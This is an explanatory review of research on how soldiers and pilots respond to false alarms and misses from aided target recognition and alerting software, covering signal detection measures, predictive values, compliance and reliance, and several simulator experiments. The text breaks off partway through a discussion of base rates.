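# False alarms, misses and soldiers' reliance on aided target recognition

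## How target recognition aids err and how people respond to them

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that marks or labels possible targets in sensor imagery for a person, who then decides what to do. The imagery may come from a thermal camera, an ordinary camera or a radar, and the person may be a gunner, a helicopter pilot or a soldier on foot. Like any detector, the software can signal a target that isn't there (a false alarm) or fail to signal one that is (a miss). Engineers can adjust the threshold, which is the strength of evidence required to mark a target. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. An aid is false-alarm-prone if most of its errors are false alarms, and miss-prone if most are misses.

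The setting also affects the person who uses the aid. A soldier who has checked many alerts and found nothing may take longer over the next one, while one whose aid has never missed a target may stop searching. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested both possibilities, mostly with simulated aids whose errors they scripted in advance. Their results are therefore evidence about how people behave, and provide little evidence about how accurate today's recognition software is.

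### What the aid does and what it leaves to the soldier

The US Army has pursued aided target recognition for more than four decades. Its laboratories had evaluated over 75 versions by the time Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) published their review, *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*. More recently, Edwards (2025), in *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, described Army tests of an aid that identifies tanks, and DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Army had asked industry for recognition tools to help soldiers find threats while breaching obstacles. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes a plan to put such software on small drones that would detect threats and report them to a squad.

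*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011), written for the Army Research Laboratory, describes the stages of a typical algorithm. The software cleans up the image, finds regions that stand out from the background, measures features of each region, and compares those features with stored templates or models of known targets. Newer aids often use neural networks that learn from example images to find objects. With both approaches, the user sees an annotation over the scene, such as a box around a vehicle.

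The simplest annotation only cues the soldier to look in a certain direction, while others give more detail about the object. The 1997 review by Ratches and colleagues gave the military's terms for the levels of detail. Detection separates an object from background and sensor noise. Classification distinguishes a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, recognition distinguishes a tank from an armoured personnel carrier, and identification names the exact model. Ratches noted in 2011 that performance drops markedly from detection to identification. Even a correct identification may not establish whose vehicle it is. The soldier usually remains responsible for combat identification, which means deciding whether a detected person or vehicle is friendly, hostile or neutral.

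Ratches reserved the term "automatic target recognition" for systems that decide without a person, such as a missile that finds its own target in the last seconds of flight. The important distinction is who makes the final decision, but usage is looser in practice, and the Army's 2026 request applies "automatic" to tools meant to assist soldiers.

In an early simulator study, *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), twelve Apache attack helicopter pilots searched a landscape for military vehicles, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an aid. The aid scanned the area and presented its detections as small images, the likeliest first. The pilot accepted or rejected each detection, labelled it as exactly as possible, looked for vehicles the aid had missed, and sent off a target list. Searching by hand kept the helicopter exposed for 258 seconds on average, compared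 with 37 to 61 seconds with an aid, because the pilot could drop behind cover and review the images there.

In more recent experiments, participants choose between shooting and holding fire. For *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), Gardony and colleagues tested active-duty soldiers in virtual reality and included forty in the analysis. A uniformed figure walked towards the participant, who had to judge from its camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let it pass. In some blocks, a yellow box or soft glow surrounded the figure. This highlighting did not indicate whether the figure was a friend or an enemy, and it also wrongly appeared on about a third of the civilians in the scene. For *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), Gardony, Whitig and Okano recruited 36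 active-duty soldiers and added a bar or a row of dots showing how likely the approaching figure was to be an enemy, so the aid also informed combat identification.

### Why fewer misses mean more false alarms

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering that deals with decisions on uncertain evidence, supplies the vocabulary for all of this. A scene either contains a target or does not, and the aid either alerts or stays silent, which makes four outcomes:

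- a hit is an alert with a target present;
- a miss is silence with a target present;
- a false alarm is an alert with no target present;
- a correct rejection is silence with no target present.

The hit rate, H, is the share of target scenes that produce an alert. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of empty scenes that do.

The aid bases each alert or silence on a score for how target-like the scene appears. Scenes with targets score higher on average, but scores vary. A tank under a camouflage net may score low, and a sun-warmed rock may score high in a thermal image. Plotted on one axis, the scores form two overlapping humps, one for empty scenes and one for scenes with targets. The threshold is a vertical line through both humps, and the aid alerts on every scene whose score falls to the right of it.

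Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example in which the humps are normal curves of equal width with peaks two standard deviations apart. With the line half a standard deviation above the centre of the empty-scene hump, the detector catches 93% of signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of empty scenes. Moving the line up by one standard deviation cuts the false-alarm rate to about 7%, but the hit rate also falls, to 69%, because more of both humps now lies below the line. Improving both rates requires a better sensor or a better algorithm, which would move the humps further apart.

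The distance between the peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. It expresses how well the aid, or a person, separates targets from non-targets, whatever the threshold, and it follows from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the detector cannot tell targets from non-targets.

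De Maio and Becker built this trade-off into their simulated aids. For the better aid, which combined a thermal camera with radar, raising the chance of detecting a given target from 0.6 to 0.9 raised the average number of false alarms per scan from 0.6 to 4.5. For the poorer aid, which used only the thermal camera, the same improvement raised false alarms from 3.6 to 19.8. At the higher detection rate, with ten real vehicles in the area, the poorer aid would show the pilot about nine of them and about twenty false targets. The stricter setting produced fewer false alarms but left more real targets off the screen. Pilots missed only 42 of the 3,095 targets in the study, but more than half of those they missed with the aids had never appeared on their screen.

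The formula for d′ gives a figure independent of the threshold only if the signal and noise distributions are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal width a particularly doubtful assumption. Sensitivity also depends on where the aid is used. Ratches stressed that a curve of hits against false alarms holds only for the scenes and targets used to produce it, and an aid that did well on open ground can perform poorly on cluttered ground. Field testers also count false alarms per square degree of view or per square kilometre, because they cannot tell how many non-targets a hillside contains. Experiments with separate scenes avoid that difficulty, which is one reason researchers like them.

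### How often an alert, or a silence, is right

A soldier looking at an alert does not know the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, and would not be much helped by either. The useful quantity is the predictive value, the probability that an alert, or a silence, is correct. It depends on the threshold, on sensitivity and on the base rate, the share of inspected scenes that really contain targets. If p is the base rate,

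probability that an alert is right = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

probability that a silence is wrong = (1 − H)p / [(1 − H)p + (1 − F)(1 − p)]

Suppose an aid with a d′ of 2.5 inspects 5,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a target (a base rate of 2%). At this sensitivity, a loose threshold might give a false-alarm rate of 20% and a hit rate of 95%. A strict threshold might give a false-alarm rate of 1% and a hit rate of 57%.

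| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 95 | 57 |
| Misses | 5 | 43 |
| False alarms | 980 | 49 |
| Correct rejections | 3,920 | 4,851 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 54% |
| Share of silences that are wrong | 0.1% | 0.9% |

The software distinguishes targets from non-targets equally well in both columns, but the soldier's experience of it is very different. Under the loose setting, ten alerts in eleven are false. Compared with the strict setting, it produces about 24 more false alarms for each additional target it finds. Under the strict setting, an alert is slightly more likely than not to be real, but the aid misses 43 of the 100 targets. Because targets are rare, silence under either setting usually means there is no target. It is wrong about once in 800 times with the loose threshold and about once in 114 with the strict one. A soldier would notice the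 false alarms within minutes, but could work through a great many silences before learning from them which kind of aid this was.

A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade* relays an Army general's statement that an aid could identify targets with 98% accuracy. In the example above, the strict setting is right in 98% of scenes, but an aid that never alerts would be right just as often.

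How often an aid's alerts and silences are right depends heavily on the base rate, which is also where experiments differ most from the field. If half of the 5,000 scenes held targets, 83% of the loose setting's alerts would be right, and 98% of the strict setting's. Silences would be wrong 6% of the time under the loose setting and 30% under the strict one. Researchers tend to use high base rates because participants must meet enough targets and errors in an hour or two to produce meaningful results. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two experiments, each with twelve student pilots, in which an aid warned of approaching aircraft and about half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course. Even the aid that was prone to false alarms was right in about 70% of its alerts. Wickens and Colcombe warned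 that this figure can fall well below one half where the events are rare, and that people may then react much more strongly to false alarms. Participants in such studies have met fewer false alarms, and many more misses, than users of a similar aid would where targets are scarce.

### Compliance, reliance and their failures

Dependence on the aid can take the form of compliance or reliance. Compliance is acting on the aid's alerts. Reliance is taking no precaution while the aid is silent, for example leaving the treeline unscanned because no box has appeared there. Wickens and Colcombe took both terms from the engineer Joachim Meyer, who treated compliance and reliance as responses to different information in his account of warnings.

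The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the proportion of trials on which the person's answer matches the aid's. It has to be compared with the person's answers on trials without the aid, because someone who would have spotted the tank anyway agrees with the aid without relying on it. Trials on which the aid is wrong give better evidence, because a person who makes the same error far more often than when working alone has probably taken it from the aid.

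Response time can separate compliance from reliance. Wickens and Colcombe had pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target box while watching a traffic display in the corner of the screen. The researchers took a quick response to a correct alert as a sign of high compliance, and a slow response to a conflict the aid had missed as a sign of high reliance, because the delay suggested that the pilot had left the monitoring to the aid.

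The joystick task also served as a measure of reliance on the aid. Pilots who trust the aid when it is silent can keep their eyes on the flying, so their tracking should improve. A lower alert threshold helps tracking by giving pilots less reason to monitor the traffic display during silences, but it also produces more alerts, which interrupt tracking. A change in second-task performance is therefore hard to interpret without another measure.

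Eye movements come closer than outcomes to showing whether a person checked. In the 2022 virtual-reality study, Gardony and colleagues recorded how soon each soldier glanced at the approaching figure and how long the soldier looked at the figure, the civilians, the windows and the surroundings. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, built a gaze-based measure for a drone-monitoring task because outcomes alone can conceal whether users verified what the AI told them. Someone who accepts a correct alert without checking it gets the same score as someone who looks carefully first. In a spatial reasoning task, Cao and Huang, in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the larger the share of time people spent looking at the AI's suggestion, the more they agreed with it. That supports using gaze to measure reliance, though people could also look at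 a suggestion for a long time because they doubt it. Time spent looking at the raw scene is probably better evidence of checking.

The cry-wolf effect is a slower, rarer or more doubtful response to alerts after many false ones. Some doubt is sensible when ten alerts in eleven are false, but it does harm when a soldier doubts one of the 95 that are real. Complacency is checking too little because the aid is assumed to be right. It is easily confused with reliance. If the aid's silence is wrong once in 800 times, a soldier who does not search during it may be making good use of limited attention. To call that complacent, a researcher has to show that the risk warranted more checking than the soldier did.

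Misuse means depending on an aid more, overall, than its accuracy warrants, and disuse means depending on it less. Ratches described the most extreme form of disuse in ground combat, where false alarms can be so frequent that the operator switches the aid off and loses its hits as well. As evidence of misuse, Wickens and Colcombe cited earlier findings that people may keep depending on an aid that is right less than about 75% of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. Identifying either one requires a standard for how much people should depend on the aid, and that standard must account for how serious each kind of error is as well as how often it happens.

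Researchers disagree about whether false alarms or misses do more harm to the operator's part of the task. Some argue that false alarms reduce compliance with the aid's alerts, while misses reduce reliance on it when it gives no alert. Others hold that false alarms are worse because they reduce trust in both cases. Researchers most concerned about unchecked acceptance see a greater danger in operators who accept the aid's output, right or wrong, and stop looking for themselves. Some doubt that there is a general answer, since the worse error may depend on the operator and the other demands of the task.

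## The view that each error damages a different behaviour

In Joachim Meyer's account, an alert and a silence are separate messages, and each type of error gives the user a reason to doubt only one of them. False alarms should lower compliance with alerts without affecting reliance on silence, while misses should do the opposite. Meyer first suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an experiment in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to the warnings' accuracy but never fully stopped responding to worthless ones. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) then set out a general analysis of how people respond to warnings and how they ought to respond.

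### Why a rational user would keep the two apart

The loosely set aid in the earlier example inspected 5,000 scenes, 100 of which contained targets. If a search by eye always finds the target, and overlooking a target is 200 times as bad as the effort of searching a scene, then a search is worthwhile when the chance of a target is above 1 in 200. When this aid gives no alarm, a target is present in about 1 in 800 scenes, so the soldier should not search those scenes.

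Suppose engineers eliminate 900 of the aid's 980 false alarms without losing any hits. The share of alerts that are right rises from 9% to 54%, which gives the soldier good reason to drop other work sooner when one appears. About one silence in 965 is then wrong, and the soldier should still not search silent scenes. If the aid instead kept all its false alarms but missed 43 targets rather than 5, about one silence in 92 would be wrong, and the soldier should start searching silent scenes.

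The separation is imperfect when stated in terms of errors, because an aid that misses more targets also produces fewer true alerts. In the last case, this lowers the share of alerts that are right from 9% to 5.5%. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, avoid this problem by using predictive values instead. On their account, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often the aid is right when it gives no alert.

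Someone who trusts the aid's alerts and its silence equally would do worse than someone who judges them separately. They would needlessly search scenes without alerts when the aid often raises false alarms but almost never misses, and hesitate over real targets when it often misses but its alerts are nearly always right. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) therefore described full independence between compliance and reliance as an optimal response, though they noted that Meyer had only implied this.

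The account also predicts that false alarms will slow people's response to alerts when they have other work to do. Misses should harm that other work, because people keep looking away from it to check for themselves.

### The drone-control experiments

Dixon and Wickens (2006) looked for this pattern in two experiments, reported in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each participant flew a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched the ground for targets and monitored four gauges for system failures. The gauges were easy to read, with green and red zones. An aid sounded an alert when it registered a system failure, but it did not help with the other tasks.

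*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the accuracy of the imperfect aids. Two were right 64% of the time. One of these, prone to false alarms, caught 94% of failures, but only 67% of its alerts were right. The other, prone to misses, caught 67% of failures, and 94% of its alerts were right. A third aid was right 80% of the time and produced false alarms and misses equally often.

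With the poorer aids, false alarms were associated with worse performance on system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent. But none of the three aids clearly helped. Rein and colleagues made two comparisons between each aid and unaided performance, and performance was better without the aid in all six. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, one for each of the 64% aids.

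These experiments inferred attention from performance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a follow-up, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which was published before the original experiments. The pilots flew to assigned targets and used a camera to answer questions about them, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. While flying, they also searched an image window for small, camouflaged targets and monitored the gauges for failures. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, after which a flashing screen and an alarm alerted pilots who had missed it.

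One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and the other two had aids that were 60% reliable. The false-alarm-prone aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the miss-prone aid made three misses and one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots in these two groups that their aid was imperfect and which error it would make more often, but not how reliable it was.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
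|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on image window, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Viewing time on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged targets found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Delay before looking at gauges, high workload* | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| System failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to failures, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

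*Measured from the alert, or from the failure itself for pilots with no aid.

The eye movements largely fit Meyer's account. Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent more time on the gauges than pilots with no aid, and less time on the image window than pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with the perfect aid, while pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long. After looking, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have spent around seven more seconds checking the gauges before they responded. That figure is rough because it comes from subtracting two averages that may not cover the same events. For pilots with no aid, for example, the average first look came later than the average response.

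With these delays, pilots using the false-alarm-prone aid detected fewer than half of the failures when they were busy with the camera, although at least two-thirds of the aid's alerts were right. Pilots with no aid detected 92% under the same conditions. Busy pilots with the miss-prone aid also did badly, but not necessarily because they complied less with its alerts, since they received no alert for the failures it missed. When workload was low, every group detected every failure. Flying and reporting on the assigned targets hardly suffered with any of the aids, which suggests that pilots protected the task they considered most important.

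### Signs that false alarms also reduced reliance

One result fits this view less well. The false-alarm-prone aid rarely missed a failure, so its users had little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent. They still spent about twice as much of their time watching the gauges as pilots with the perfect aid, and not reliably less than pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alarms had made the pilots distrust the aid in general. But the aid did miss one failure, and the pilots knew it was imperfect, so some monitoring made sense. The result doesn't show how much of the monitoring was excessive.

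Dixon and colleagues saw a similar sign in the 2006 experiments. In their reading, misses affected only reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both behaviours. They could not show this convincingly because the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive and the statistical power was low, so the experiments could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

The eye-tracking study had the same weakness. Its comparisons between two groups involved only about 15 pilots. Pilots found 89% of camouflaged targets with no aid and 61% with the miss-prone aid, but the differences among the four groups were not significant at the 5% level. The difference between the two imperfect aids in time spent on the image window also missed that level, although Wickens and colleagues treated it as significant. Each pilot also met only a handful of errors, so the pilots' behaviour may have depended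 as much on what the researchers said about the aid as on experience with it. Dixon and colleagues designed a more sensitive experiment, published in 2007, whose results counted against the view that each error damages a different behaviour.

The choice of task may also matter. The aid in these studies monitored gauges, which is a rather different task from recognising targets. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) used the drone simulator to study an aid that detected military targets alongside the operator. Dixon and colleagues reported that in this study, where the unreliable aid helped with the harder target search, its false alarms disrupted the other tasks at least as much as its misses did. This is evidence against strict independence, and it comes from the version of the task closest to aided target recognition.

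Meyer's own later work supports only half of the account. In the 2012 experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, 60 undergraduates looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". The researchers varied the accuracy of one cue while holding the other at 90%. Compliance with the red cue was much the same whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time, as Meyer's account predicts. But reliance on the green cue disappeared when red cues were right only 75% of the time. Each comparison involved 30 students, so the researchers could have overlooked a small effect of misses on compliance.

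### The estimate that an aid must be about 70% reliable

In a 2007 synthesis, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is more likely to harm performance than to improve it. According to Rein and colleagues, they drew on 16 studies that compared an imperfect aid with no aid. Participants could always see the raw information, and they knew from training or instructions that the aid made mistakes.

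Wickens and Dixon scored each of 35 comparisons. A comparison received 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies with several reliability levels received 2 or −2. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

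That interval probably makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Whether a difference is significant depends partly on the number of participants, so a small study of a harmful aid could easily receive a zero. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes instead of significance, using 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of them from the original set. Their line crossed zero at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped or harmed.

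The evidence of harm was also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from Dixon, Wickens and their colleagues, who used similar tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover. The 70% figure is therefore better evidence that poor aids can do harm when people are doing several tasks at once than that all aids become harmful at a particular point.

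It is also hard to apply to target recognition, because overall reliability depends on how many easy non-targets the evaluators count. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software comfortably passed their criterion when they counted a large set of correct rejections, and failed when they counted none. The loosely set aid in the earlier example is right in 80% of scenes, well above the threshold, yet ten of its eleven alerts are false.

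### Setting the threshold if the account is right

If false alarms and misses damage different behaviours, the best threshold depends on which behaviour matters more in the job. Where the user has other demanding work and can safely check an alert a little late, the designer should set the threshold low, so that the user can concentrate on that work while the aid is silent. Where alerts need an immediate response and the user has little else to do, a higher threshold is better, because the user will have less reason to doubt an alert and will have time to keep watch during silences. Telling users separately how often alerts and silences are right would also help.

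Wickens and Colcombe offer some support for the low setting. The aid in their second experiment caught 91% of aircraft conflicts, compared with 78% in the first, but its false-alarm rate rose from 29% to 47%. Pilots complied less with its alerts but tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that four false alarms for every miss could be justified. The two settings were tested in separate small experiments, so differences between the groups may explain part of the improvement.

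The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study could also take time to respond. The researchers had expected that slower responses might improve accuracy, because whether two aircraft will conflict becomes clearer over time. But a soldier who waits before responding to a real threat may be in greater danger.

A low threshold also produces extra alerts, which take time to check however much the user trusts the aid. In the earlier example, the loose setting would give a soldier about ten times as many alerts to check as the strict one. Even a soldier who completely trusted the aid when it was silent could spend more time checking those alerts than that trust had saved.

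## The view that false alarms do more harm

A low threshold gives soldiers extra alerts to check, and the lost time may not be the only harm. According to Dixon and colleagues, misses affect only people's trust in the aid when it gives no alert, while false alarms reduce that trust and also make people slower to act on alerts. If they are right, an aid that mostly gives false alarms does more harm than one that makes the same number of errors but mostly misses targets.

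### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) studied how warnings lose credibility when the threat does not arrive. The experiments began with a simple threat and moved on to situations in which people could protect themselves or had a task to perform. One chapter covers attempts to restore credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

Much of that work concerned fear. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) studied how often busy people respond to alarms. While 138 students worked on other tasks, they received alarms of low, medium or high urgency, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they could expect to be true, which is known as probability matching. The rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

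If people cannot check an alarm, and every wrong decision does equal harm, matching the share of alarms they answer to the share that are true is a poor strategy. When three alarms in four are true, someone who answers them all is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random three-quarters of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). When only one alarm in four is true, matching again gives 62.5%, and ignoring every alarm gives 75%. But ignoring every alarm also means ignoring every real emergency, so matching may be a compromise between being right often and never missing anything important.

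### An experiment with 32 false alarms or 32 misses

Bliss's result fits Meyer's account. To show that false alarms do more harm than misses, researchers needed evidence that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. Dixon and colleagues designed their 2007 experiment to look for that evidence.

Dixon and colleagues recruited 32 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to stop a ball drifting from its target, while watching a gauge lower down on the screen. The researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. A bar showed thousands and a needle showed hundreds, so the student had to combine them and judge whether the total lay within a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, that changed on every trial. A reading outside the range meant that the system had failed, and the student had to press a key as quickly as possible. The instructions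 gave the two tasks equal priority.

After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the system failed in half of them. One group had no aid, and the others had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it registered a failure. One aid was perfect, and two were right on 60% of trials. Each student with an imperfect aid experienced 32 errors, plus more in practice, which was far more than the pilots in the drone experiments had experienced. The researchers excluded one student from the miss-prone group, whose tracking was unusually poor, leaving seven people in that group and eight in each of the others.

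| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid's hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Aid's misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Aid's false alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Aid's correct rejections | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all trials | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alert | 0.91 s* | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
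| Agreement with true alerts | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Agreement with correct silences | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Agreement with misses | – | – | – | 5% |

*On the corresponding trials, without an alert.

Students with the false-alarm-prone aid were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with the miss-prone aid, and took more than twice as long to respond. The false-alarm-prone group also did worse on both measures than students with no aid. The miss-prone group did not differ significantly from the unaided group on either measure.

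The delay after true alerts is the mildest form of the cry-wolf effect. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid eventually agreed with 93% of true alerts, but apparently only after checking the gauge. Some checking was reasonable, because only 40 of the aid's 72 alerts were right. But unaided students took about half as long to report failures, so the alerts seem to have slowed people down. Misses had no such effect on compliance, as students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

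The agreement rates are harder to interpret. Students accepted 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the misses. Dixon and colleagues took the 35% as a sign of low compliance, since students had rejected about two-thirds of the false alarms. But accepted false alarms account for most of the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The rates in the table imply that students with the false-alarm-prone aid reported a failure on about 30% of the trials without one, compared with 18% for the miss-prone group. The two groups caught similar shares of real failures, 93% and 96%. The cry-wolf effect can explain the slow responses, but the students' errors came mainly from believing false alarms rather than dismissing true ones.

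Misses were also easier to correct than false alarms. After a missed failure, the needle stayed outside the permitted range for at least 18 seconds, so a student who looked at the gauge late could still report the failure. A student who accepted a false alarm could not take the answer back. This may explain part of the gap between 35% and 5%.

### How tracking revealed a loss of reliance

Failures and false alarms always began between 5 and 12 seconds into a trial. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking only up to that moment, while every aid was still silent. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so the students using it had nothing to gain by watching for failures while it was silent. If false alarms had reduced only compliance, they should have tracked the ball as well as the students with the perfect aid.

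They tracked it significantly worse, probably because they were watching the gauge instead of relying on the aid's silence. The result was the same when the researchers counted only trials with no failure and no alert. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance.

The body of evidence is also small. The experiment compared two groups of eight students, and each student with the false-alarm-prone aid had only eight trials in which it stayed silent throughout. Students may have looked at the gauge early for reasons other than distrust, such as preparing for an alert that came on nine trials in ten. The evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses comes from the gauge task. Average tracking error was about a third higher with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

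### False marks in a search for tanks

*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) compared false alarms and misses in a search for tanks, a task closer to a soldier's. The US Army's night-vision laboratory funded the study. The 140 participants were 83 students and 57 online workers. The researchers did not recruit soldiers, because they considered the task simple enough to need no military training.

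Participants clicked on every tank they could find in still pictures of grassland, with no time limit. They searched nine scenes alone and then 54 scenes with an aid, which placed a picture of a tank above each object it detected. The aid left some tanks unmarked for one group, while for the other it marked every tank but also some houses. Its reliability was different in each of the six blocks of nine scenes, ranging from 25% to 100%. Participants knew that some versions of the aid would be more accurate than others, and had practised with the best and the worst.

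False marks did much more harm than missing marks. As they became more common, participants missed more tanks and clicked on more objects that were not tanks. The researchers estimated that even a few false marks made participants miss more tanks than they did with no aid, although the aid marked every tank. Missing marks never had this effect, even when the aid marked only a quarter of the tanks. Overall, participants with the false-alarm-prone aid were more than four times as likely to miss a tank and twice as likely to click on a wrong object. False marks did the most harm when tanks were distant.

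Participants spent less time on each scene as false marks increased, and more time as missing marks increased. They also reported that missing marks drained them more. Monfort and colleagues suggested that participants worked harder to make up for missing marks but gave up too early when there were many false ones. Trust fell by a similar amount in both groups, so participants may not have realised how much more the false marks were hurting them.

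Participants accepted a larger share of the false marks and missed more of the correctly marked tanks, so they had become worse at telling tanks from houses or were making less effort to do so. A cry-wolf effect, in which false marks simply make people doubt the aid, would instead have led them to reject more marks of both kinds.

The design makes the size of the effect uncertain. The researchers counted 36 objects in each block as targets, but in the false-alarm condition some of these were falsely marked houses. At 25% reliability, the false-alarm group had only nine real tanks to find, while the other group had 36. People with fewer tanks to click on would finish sooner even if they searched just as carefully, so the shorter search times are weak evidence that they gave up. Having fewer tanks to find may also have made people more likely to overlook one.

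This problem was smaller at 85% reliability, where one group had 30 tanks and the other 36. But Monfort and colleagues estimated the effect at each reliability level from a regression across all the blocks, so their estimate for fairly accurate aids also depends on the blocks with very few tanks.

The task also made misses unusually easy to cope with. When the aid failed to mark a tank, participants were no worse off than without it, and they had unlimited time and nothing else to do. A soldier who turns to other work when the aid marks nothing can't compensate so easily. Monfort and colleagues acknowledged that misses might become the harder error to compensate for in a more difficult search.

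### When targets are rare

Both experiments compared false alarms and misses in equal numbers. Where targets are rare, engineers will hardly ever have to choose between equal numbers of the two, because an aid cannot miss more targets than there are. If 2% of scenes contain a target, an aid with no false alarms is right at least 98% of the time, so it could not be only 60% reliable, as the miss-prone aid in the 2007 experiment was.

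In the earlier example with 5,000 scenes, avoiding 931 false alarms means missing another 38 targets. A finding that 32 false alarms do more harm than 32 misses does not show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

In the 2007 experiment, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts were right, and 44% of the miss-prone aid's silences were wrong. With the same two aids, if only 2% of trials had a failure, about 2.5% of the alerts would be right and 1.6% of the silences would be wrong.

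Figures this low for alerts do occur in real use. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites research from the early 2000s in which typically more than 90% of alarms from software that detects attacks on computer networks were false. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts warning controllers in West Africa of possible conflicts between aircraft and judged 313 false.

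The 2007 experiment may therefore understate how much false alarms reduce compliance in the field. But it may also understate the harm from misses. Users of the miss-prone aid knew from experience that nearly half of its silences were wrong, so they had good reason to watch the gauge. Someone whose aid is wrong in one silence out of 60 would have much less reason to look, and would probably catch fewer than 95% of the targets the aid missed.

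In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested the effect of the base rate in four experiments with 256 students. The students worked in a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm system flagged faulty containers while they did one or two other tasks. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faults and gave a false alarm on 40% of sound containers. The researchers varied the share of containers that were faulty from roughly 5% to 80%, which raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%.

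When students could not check an alarm, the cry-wolf effect was strong. When only one alarm in ten was true, they responded to only about 16% of alarms by the second half of the experiment. That was mostly sensible, since responding to a false alarm carried the same penalty as ignoring a true one, and ignoring every alarm would have made them right 90% of the time.

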